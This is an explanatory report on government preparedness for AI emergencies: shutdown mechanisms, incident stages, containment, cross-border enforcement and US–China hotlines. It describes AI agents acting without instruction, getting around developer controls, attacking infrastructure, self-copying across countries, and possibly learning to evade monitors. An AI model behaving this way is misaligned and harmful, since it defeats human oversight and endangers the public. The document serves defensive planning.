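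The international standard for emergency stop buttons on factory machines says the buttons must add to guards and other protections, not replace them. It also requires that releasing the button does not restart the machine, so somebody has to decide that it is safe to start again. Both rules would suit AI. A government could require companies to meet their ordinary security duties regardless of any shutdown power, and to get approval before switching a suspended system back on.

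Exercises are the best way to find out whether a shutdown mechanism works. Telling staff to suspend one test account on a Sunday night would show how long they take to find it, and would cost very little. Closing a whole data centre for practice would be much more disruptive, so staff are least likely to have rehearsed the most drastic orders.

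## How would a government run the response?

A shutdown order is only one step in a response. If an AI agent is changing the settings on a water company's pumps, somebody also has to keep clean water flowing, tell people whether it is safe to drink and later find out what went wrong. These stages overlap, since officials may be containing one part of an attack before they know about another. Each stage still involves a different decision.

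| Stage | Decision | Information needed | Usual way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Should this report wake a senior official? | What the victim or developer has seen, and whether anyone else has seen it | The report stays with somebody who does not recognise its importance |
| Verify | Is the threat real, and is AI behind it? | Logs from the victim, the cloud company and the developer | Officials wait for certainty, or accept the first explanation |
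| Decide who leads | Which minister and which official are in charge? | Which services and legal powers are involved | Several departments each manage a part |
| Contain | What should stop, and how widely? | Where the agent is running and which passwords it holds | Staff stop one copy and miss the others |
| Keep services going | Whose needs come first? | What depends on the affected systems, and how long stocks will last | Several operators' fallback plans rely on the same supplier |
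| Inform the public | What should people hear, and when? | What they can safely do | Officials stay silent, or announce a cause that turns out to be wrong |
| Restore | Is it safe to switch things back on? | Tests of the repaired systems | Pressure to reopen cuts the tests short |
| Investigate | Who examines the failure, and with what powers? | Records from every company involved | Somebody has deleted the evidence, or a company withholds it |

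### Detecting and verifying the threat

In a 2024 study, Wasil and colleagues examined how the American government would notice the threat in each of three scenarios, pass the warning upwards and respond. They expected employees of AI developers to be among the first to see danger, so they recommended that officials regularly interview researchers at the leading developers, place inspectors inside the companies (as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations), and staff a hotline with people who would recognise an AI emergency. Otherwise a junior official might receive a serious warning and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who doesn't see why it matters.

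The events of 2026 suggest this would catch only some cases, because developers were often slow to learn what their agents had done. Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He counted roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. A hotline therefore needs to take calls from victims too. Few will know AI is involved, so whoever answers should ask about signs of it, such as settings that change back seconds after staff correct them.

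Verifying the warning is harder. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. These define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an outsider hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The distinction helps a developer decide whether to fix its model or shut out an intruder. But the water company sees the same commands either way, so officials should protect the pumps without waiting to learn which kind of incident it is.

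Officials also have to judge how serious the threat is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the Apollo Research playbook that compared definitions of loss of control, reviewed published scenarios and rated 12 of them by how much harm they would do and how hard that harm would be to stop. They suggest three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily.
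- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions people will "cry wolf" over minor events and make everyone sceptical of serious ones. Their scale is useful for planning but less useful early in an incident, when nobody knows how hard the agent will be to stop. A duty officer could give a provisional rating and set a time, perhaps two hours later, to revise it.

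### Who leads, and what do they contain?

Responding to the attack on the water company could involve the department responsible for water, the national cyber agency, the police and the government's AI specialists. Wasil and colleagues propose an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the White House's pandemic office, to write plans, coordinate departments and alert the president. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), instead proposes a standing group of existing agencies, led jointly by the National Security Council and the White House science office. It also proposes making the government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, the lead agency on AI risks.

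Egan and colleagues use the Cyber Response Group as their model. It brings together senior officials from across the American government, meets regularly even when there is no emergency, and can set up a team to run a response, as it did after Russian spies compromised SolarWinds software in 2020. A group like this could act faster at the start of an emergency because its members already command staff and hold legal powers, whereas a new office would have to persuade those officials to act. But a dedicated office might be better at keeping plans current. According to Egan and colleagues, the American plan for national cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision.

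Whoever leads the response, some decisions must be made within minutes. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. On 30 November CISA urged organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack. A water company's night engineer should be able to disconnect the pumps from the internet without asking anyone, but a minister should decide whether to close a data centre.

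Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government should respond to a runaway model within 48 hours by halting its development, securing its weights and gathering AI and security experts. These steps are sensible, but they depend on officials knowing which developer to call. After the break-in at Hugging Face, more than a week passed before anyone knew which developer that was.

Containment also takes more than switching off one machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop pointed out in May 2026 that an agent may hold passwords for several services, which staff may also have to revoke. The October practices also recommend automatically stopping the affected agents, pausing similar ones and checking whether those were involved too. OpenAI's clean-up in July shows why these steps are needed, because the company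 found another version of its model running days after staff thought they had stopped them all.

In their 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They considered ordinary defences such as firewalls essential but possibly insufficient, and recommended that developers prepare faster and more flexible ones. Stix and colleagues put more emphasis on limiting an agent's permissions in advance. If an agent can reach only the files and tools its task requires, responders have much less access to revoke. This approach takes fewer resources and doesn't require anyone to understand why the model behaves as it does, but it only helps when operators follow it, and a criminal running an open-weight model will give the model every permission available.

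### Keeping services going and telling the public

The studies of AI emergencies cover stopping the dangerous system more than looking after the people it affects. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which reported on British emergency planning on 16 November 2026, is more useful on looking after people. Its chair, Baroness Coussins, described how a cyberattack could lead to a power cut, a transport shutdown and then empty shops. About 95% of the food sold in Britain passes through nine retailers, according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026).

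Officials therefore need to know in advance which services share a supplier and how long each can manage without it. If the water company can run its pumps by hand for two days but a hospital has only six hours of stored water, the first tanker should go to the hospital. The committee wants water companies to demonstrate that they can maintain emergency supplies through a long outage, according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats*. A demonstration would be better evidence than a written plan, because two companies' plans might rely on hiring the same tankers.

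The committee also told ministers to stop being "squeamish" about explaining threats to the public, and said the evidence suggested that candour would reassure people. That evidence is about willingness to prepare, so it is a weaker guide to what ministers should say during an attack whose cause they don't know. The safest message probably separates advice from explanation. For example, ministers could say that the water is safe to drink, pressure will be low until noon, nobody yet knows who is responsible, and the next announcement is at eight. People can act on the advice even if officials later change their minds about the cause.

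The announcement also has to reach people whose internet or phones have failed. The committee wants the government to scrap its plan to switch off terrestrial television because it thinks the switch-off would weaken emergency communication. Television needs electricity, so battery radios and local officials would be important for reaching people in a long power cut.

### Restoring and investigating

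Restarting too early is an easy mistake, because every hour of delay costs money and the people who want to reopen can usually show that something has been repaired. In July OpenAI tightened its controls after an outage and resumed its tests, but the next day an agent found a new way around the controls.

The October practices set a higher standard. Operators should rebuild from verified copies, check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Senior leaders should approve the restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) If the incident happened during training, the developer should also make sure its remedy does not make later misbehaviour harder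 to detect. Simply penalising the model for whatever the monitors caught might teach it to avoid them.

An investigation depends on decisions made the first night about what evidence to keep. An AI system may behave differently when run again, so investigators can't count on reproducing the incident. The October practices therefore call for keeping the weights, the logs and even records of the actions that controls blocked. Keeping this data can conflict with privacy rules and with a company's policy of deleting old data, so lawyers should settle the conflict in advance.

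Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents. Its predecessor, the Cyber Safety Review Board, examined a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of the cause, and the board found that the company had made a series of avoidable errors and had an inadequate security culture.

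That board had part-time members, could not compel companies to give evidence, and completed only three major investigations. Companies became reluctant to cooperate with its inquiry into Chinese intrusions at telecoms firms, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues would give the new board full-time members and the power to demand evidence, and would legally protect companies that cooperate. The Microsoft case is a good argument for an independent board, because the company's own account was wrong. A board with members from technology companies would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest, since those members could be judging their competitors.

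### Plan for named scenarios or build general capacity?

Two studies of how governments should prepare differ mainly in emphasis. Wasil and colleagues want plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers for activating them, flowcharts of what to do and contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. Egan and colleagues start from three general capacities: noticing new risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. They also want "policy playbooks" listing the legal powers that would suit particular risks, separate from the incident playbooks that responders would follow.

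Britain's experience with Covid-19 is a strong argument against relying on forecasts. The government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks but expected influenza. A House of Lords committee heard that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By January 2023 about 211,000 had died, according to a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023). The committee had by then concluded that the government should build general resilience instead of trying to predict separate risks, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*.

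The Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion, because it fits none of the three scenarios in Wasil and colleagues' study. Their loss of control scenario begins with an AI system that rapidly speeds up AI research and might end with it releasing a pandemic, whereas the attackers were a group of agents trying to pass a test. The other two scenarios involve stolen weights and biological weapons. A duty officer could have spent an hour looking for the right plan without finding one.

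One weakness of general capacity is that officials can claim to have it without being able to do anything in particular. Working through scenarios helps them find what is missing. If they rehearsed a theft of model weights, for example, they would soon find that no order can retrieve the copy, which is why Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on prevention in that case. The best arrangement is probably one main plan organised by stage, which is also easier to keep up to date than ten, with a few single-page supplements for cases that need different first steps. Officials would then practise with many varied scenarios.

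China has largely taken this approach by adding AI to a system built for all disasters. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for warning signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that applies the same phases to companies offering generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

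Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compared these documents with European and American rules. They found that China's existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and that its preparations for catastrophe were underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to specific safety measures that would apply if a model became dangerously capable. They say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them.

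Prevention is clearly the better investment when the harm is irreversible. But the proposal depends on developers, and a water company would still need an emergency response if it came under attack from a modified open-weight model or from a model whose developer ignored the rules. Zhang and colleagues examined what China has written down, which doesn't show how well its officials would carry it out.

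### What happened in exercises?

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a crisis simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI developer might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. Some played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign governments, including China's.

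The teams had trouble confirming what was true, agreeing on a proportionate response and coordinating across organisations with different priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The designers made the intelligence ambiguous on purpose, so the teams' confusion is weak evidence of how often real intelligence would be that poor. The lack of an agreed procedure is a more useful finding, because a government can fix it. The players in RAND's exercise on the Los Angeles attack faced similar uncertainty, as they could not tell whether China or a rogue AI was responsible.

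CISA's exercises were closer to a rehearsal. The first, in June 2024, included the FBI, the NSA and the office that coordinates American intelligence, along with Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Palantir. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sent observers. CISA held a second in September and used both to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. Even if such exercises don't change policy, the officials who take part learn whom to call at companies such as OpenAI.

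British exercises have not yet tested much of this. The government plans its largest home defence exercise in recent history, Albiston Shadow, for 2027, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. It will test the response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking but need not include an AI agent. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests of financial firms. Its chair, Dame Meg Hillier, was not confident that the financial system could cope with a major AI incident, according to The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'*.

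A good exercise should be hard enough to expose failures that would embarrass its organisers. They could start it without warning on a Sunday night, give the players a false first explanation and make the usual conference-call system unavailable. They could time how long the players take to reach someone able to suspend an account, and publish the result a few months later, after fixing the worst problems.

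### How ready are governments in late 2026?

CISA's January 2025 playbook is probably the closest thing the United States has to an official plan for AI incidents. It mainly explains how companies can voluntarily share information with the government. Its definition of an incident, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), covers threats to an AI system and to other systems that it enables or creates, so it is a poor fit for an AI agent attacking an unrelated organisation's water pumps.

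NIST plans to fill the gap by updating its main guidance on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The water company would need the second part. The October practices are already available, but they are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The TechRadar article objects that they therefore offer little to victims. The objection is fair, even though the company of the article's author would probably benefit from more attention to victims.

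CISA reported on 30 November that it had already responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal bodies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, though it did not say how many. The attackers used familiar methods, but faster and on a larger scale, so well-rehearsed ordinary cyber plans should still deal with many such attacks.

Britain is at an earlier stage, and as far as is known, the government has not published a plan. When the Cabinet Office announced its work on AI agent incidents on 12 October, it acknowledged that the task would require new expertise and capabilities. The announcement is still useful because it gives the problem to two bodies with relevant specialists, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute.

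A response to an AI emergency would also rely on the general emergency system, which the Lords committee called "out of date, underfunded and untested". Existing plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that trigger each other, according to *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026). The committee wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official, and a legal duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests. The Cabinet Office said it would review the report carefully.

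The committee's criticism is stronger evidence than a survey by the security firm NCC Group, in which 47% of MPs thought Britain was unprepared for a major attack on infrastructure. Most MPs have no special knowledge of the subject, and NCC Group sells cyber security services. In ITPro's *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance*, Mark Molyneux of Commvault, another technology company, argued that new job titles would not by themselves make the country more resilient. A resilience minister would change very little without the power to make the health and energy departments rehearse together.

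### Staff, contacts and authority

Keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee averages about 34 after holidays, training and illness. Egan and colleagues proposed that CAISI have 100 staff, only ten of them cyber specialists, and a budget of $59.2 million, including $5 million for computing. Keeping two specialists on duty day and night would occupy all ten, leaving none to test models, which is the work Egan and colleagues intended for them. A government that wants its testing centre to respond at any hour needs to hire more people or share a rota with its cyber agency.

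The contact list should name a person and a deputy at each major AI developer, cloud company, data-centre operator and network company, and at the hospitals and utilities that may need help. Each must have the authority to act or be able to wake someone who does. Staff should ring the numbers every few months and keep a paper copy of the list. NIST's workshop also discussed stronger contracts, because a model's developer, its reseller and the cloud company may each assume that another will report a problem.

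Legal authority needs just as much preparation. British lawyers could draft emergency regulations now, with blanks for the company and the system, so that ministers would only have to amend them in a crisis. American lawyers could list which powers fit each kind of attacker. Governments also need to decide what triggers the response. A suitable trigger might be two essential services reporting the same unexplained attack within an hour, or a developer admitting it cannot stop an AI agent.

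Such a trigger should start a conference call rather than a shutdown. A false alarm would then only disturb a few people's sleep, so the government could set the threshold low, and the "crying wolf" that worries Stix and colleagues would do much less damage. In Britain's case, many of the people on the call would be in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and British ministers cannot order them to join.

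## What can a government do when the AI runs abroad?

British ministers can give orders to companies in Britain, but the computers attacking a British network may be abroad. Suppose an AI agent is deleting appointments at British hospitals. An unknown customer runs it on rented servers in Virginia. Other people run copies of it, using an open-weight model, on their own machines in Germany, Japan and Russia.

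| Government | What it can order | What it can block | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Network companies in Britain to filter traffic; hospitals to disconnect | Connections from addresses it knows about | Action by the American cloud company and by other governments |
| United States | A search or seizure of the Virginia servers, with a judge's warrant; an end to service, if the customer is foreign and named | Payments to a customer under sanctions | Action against the private machines abroad |
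| Germany and Japan | Seizure of the machines on their own territory, usually with a court's approval | Connections from those machines | Action in Virginia and Russia |
| Russia | The same, if it wants to | The same | Action in other countries |

British officials should ring the cloud company in Virginia first, because it can suspend the account itself. If it refuses, they need American help, probably a warrant, which American prosecutors would have to request.

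### Blocking the traffic

Britain has no single gateway to the internet, so ministers would have to tell each large network company, probably through emergency regulations, to refuse connections from the addresses the agent was using. The companies can see those addresses, but encryption usually hides the contents of the traffic, and one cloud address may serve many unrelated customers.

Russia tried to block Telegram, a messaging service, in April 2018. Telegram moved between internet addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and the Russian regulator blocked more than 15 million of them. Unrelated shops and websites stopped working, while most Russians could still use Telegram. Russia gave up in June 2020. An attacking AI agent could also change addresses. Or it could send its commands through a hacked home router in Leeds, and a filter on foreign traffic would miss them.

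Hospitals can filter their own connections more precisely by blocking foreign traffic except from suppliers they need. They have to list those suppliers in advance, because much of their software may run in foreign clouds.

In September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse. Such powers might keep people in Britain from using a dangerous model, but they would not stop somebody abroad from using it against Britain.

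### Suppliers, allies and sanctions

A government has more influence over a foreign company that sells to regulated customers. Under amendments that the British government proposed in August, ministers could order an essential service to add security measures, phase out a supplier's products or stop buying them, according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The Treasury has designated five more suppliers to the financial sector as critical. Regulators can oversee the important services these firms provide to finance, but not the rest of their business, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Such rules may make an American cloud company more careful, but they don't affect the people in Germany, Japan and Russia, who sell nothing to Britain.

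Britain needs the help of foreign police to reach those people. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, but Russia never joined. Each member must keep a contact point open day and night and preserve computer records when another member asks. The treaty is more useful for saving evidence than for stopping an attack, because the police in each country still need their own legal grounds to seize a machine. A separate agreement, in force since October 2022, lets British investigators demand data about serious crimes directly from American companies, but they cannot use it to target people in the United States.

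The cyber bill could make some of this harder. According to Telecompaper, the government wants to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That list includes Germany but not Japan, though the police could presumably still use the treaty.

A government has to name a target before it can impose sanctions, so they usually come later. In February 2025 Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that rented computers to ransomware gangs. The sanctions made it risky to do business with Zservers, but they did not shut down its servers. Dutch police took 127 of them offline in Amsterdam at about the same time. Britain's National Cyber Force can also disrupt computers abroad. Ministers might consider using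 it against the Russian copies, though this would risk a dispute with Moscow.

A few uncooperative countries can undo the work of all the others if the agent copies itself. Suppose 30 copies are in countries that help Britain and 10 are in countries that do not, and each copy starts another in the same country every day. If police remove 80% of the copies in the cooperating countries each day, about five remain there after two days. But the other 10 have become 40, so the total has risen from 40 to about 45.

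A very capable model probably could not spread that fast. Even a compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs a server with several specialised chips. Governments could slow the spread by getting cloud companies to check who rents such servers. They would have much less influence over private machines, like those in the hospital case.

### Does the AI-agent clause apply to foreign companies?

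The worldwide reach that Smith fears from Britain's AI-agent clause would not be entirely new. Britain's cyber regulations already apply to foreign cloud companies that serve British customers and require them to appoint a representative in Britain.

The known wording partly supports her. The phrase "loss of oversight or control", which Miller quotes, describes what happened to an agent and doesn't restrict where its developer is based. But the government's stated aim of learning from incidents suggests a power to investigate those that affect Britain, not a general power to supervise foreign companies. The extent of the power will depend largely on the regulations.

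Smith's example of an open-weight developer is less convincing. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier only if it supplied goods or services directly to a regulated body. An American developer that sells a model to an energy company might meet that test, but a developer whose model the energy company simply downloaded probably would not.

Even a clear legal power is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American website 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so they would have good reason to answer a British demand. The clause would therefore work best against companies like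 these, which would probably cooperate without it.

In March, peers voted to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences would apply only to companies based in Britain, as de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*.

### Does Britain need its own AI?

Some people think Britain cannot have real control while it depends on foreign AI and cloud companies. The Commons science and technology committee called the public sector's reliance on a few suppliers a "clear vulnerability", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT*. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, said this reliance gives foreign governments and companies "an effective kill switch" over critical infrastructure. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss software company, 74%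 of respondents worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton gain from this worry because both sell alternatives to American products.

The export-control order of June 2026, which cut off Britain's access to two Anthropic models, is better evidence. The order was not aimed at Britain, but a future American government could use the same law to put pressure on an ally. The AI Security Institute can again test major American models before release, according to ITPro, but this testing also depends on the companies' continued cooperation.

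In June the Commons rejected an amendment, backed by twenty MPs, that would have made the government publish a plan for reducing this dependence. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat who proposed it, had joined three other MPs in asking ministers to publish a secret analysis of long-term risks, including reliance on a few global technology companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders who can see none of the analysis cannot judge how well Britain would cope if a supplier cut it off.

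The main arguments against building a British alternative are cost and time. A very large AI data centre costs tens of billions of pounds, including its chips. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That would pay for a small fraction of one such site, and the chips would probably still be American designs made in Taiwan.

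Boost proposes that the government buy British technology first, which could leave its defences weaker while British companies catch up. Smith's argument that defenders need the newest foreign models applies here too. The government's pilot schemes have used frontier AI, presumably foreign, to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its systems, according to ITPro.

The two sides are partly arguing about different problems. British data centres could keep British services running if a foreign supplier cut them off, but they would not help stop an AI agent running in Virginia. Keeping services running does not always require the best model. For example, a hospital could keep an open-weight model that no foreign government could switch off on British machines, as a backup for reading scans.

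According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), the journalist Tom Ough suggests going much further. He thinks Britain could close the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and massively expanding its data centres. This might give Britain more influence in negotiations, but it would take years, and Britain would still depend on the models foreign developers chose to publish. It would be much cheaper to start with backups for essential services.

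### What have states agreed?

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would create a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

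The matching statements are good evidence that the governments agreed on something, but they are not a treaty. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed his decision to rename it "super intelligence".

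The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so it remains only the US account. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

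Before a channel could work, each government would have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree when to tell each other. Triolo thought they would likely do so when an agent accessed websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

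The United States has not met Triolo's first condition nationally. In October the White House asked AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to a law firm's summary, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), but the request was not binding. The US government cannot tell China about an escaped agent if the developer has not reported it.

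Britain's "Manchester Compact" is still only a proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would seek agreement on it while Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
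- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes for an agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

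Prompt reporting would help most in the hospital case, because British officials could learn sooner whose agent was responsible. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, and most leading developers are in the United States. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain does have expertise to share, and Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's help. Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the institute's.

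### What can a hotline do?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. It was a teleprinter link, so each side had an exact text and time to think. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship by mistake, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. An AI channel could similarly let American officials tell Beijing that an attack came from an escaped agent and that they were trying to stop it.

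A hotline cannot make the other government answer or tell the truth. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In October 2016 the American government used a channel for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, and Russia denied that it was doing so.

Hotlines and dialogues can also lapse. In 2015 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline on cybercrime and hold regular talks, but the talks stopped after 2017. Triolo told VOA that the new channel could be useful even in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He also suggested giving it dedicated technical staff. These staff could handle most incidents themselves, but news of an attack on nuclear command systems should quickly reach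 both leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommended.

Britain is not part of the channel, so if a copy of the agent attacking British hospitals were running in China, British officials would have to contact Beijing themselves or ask Washington to pass on a message. They would do best to send details that Chinese engineers could check for themselves, such as the addresses the agent was using and the times of its attacks.
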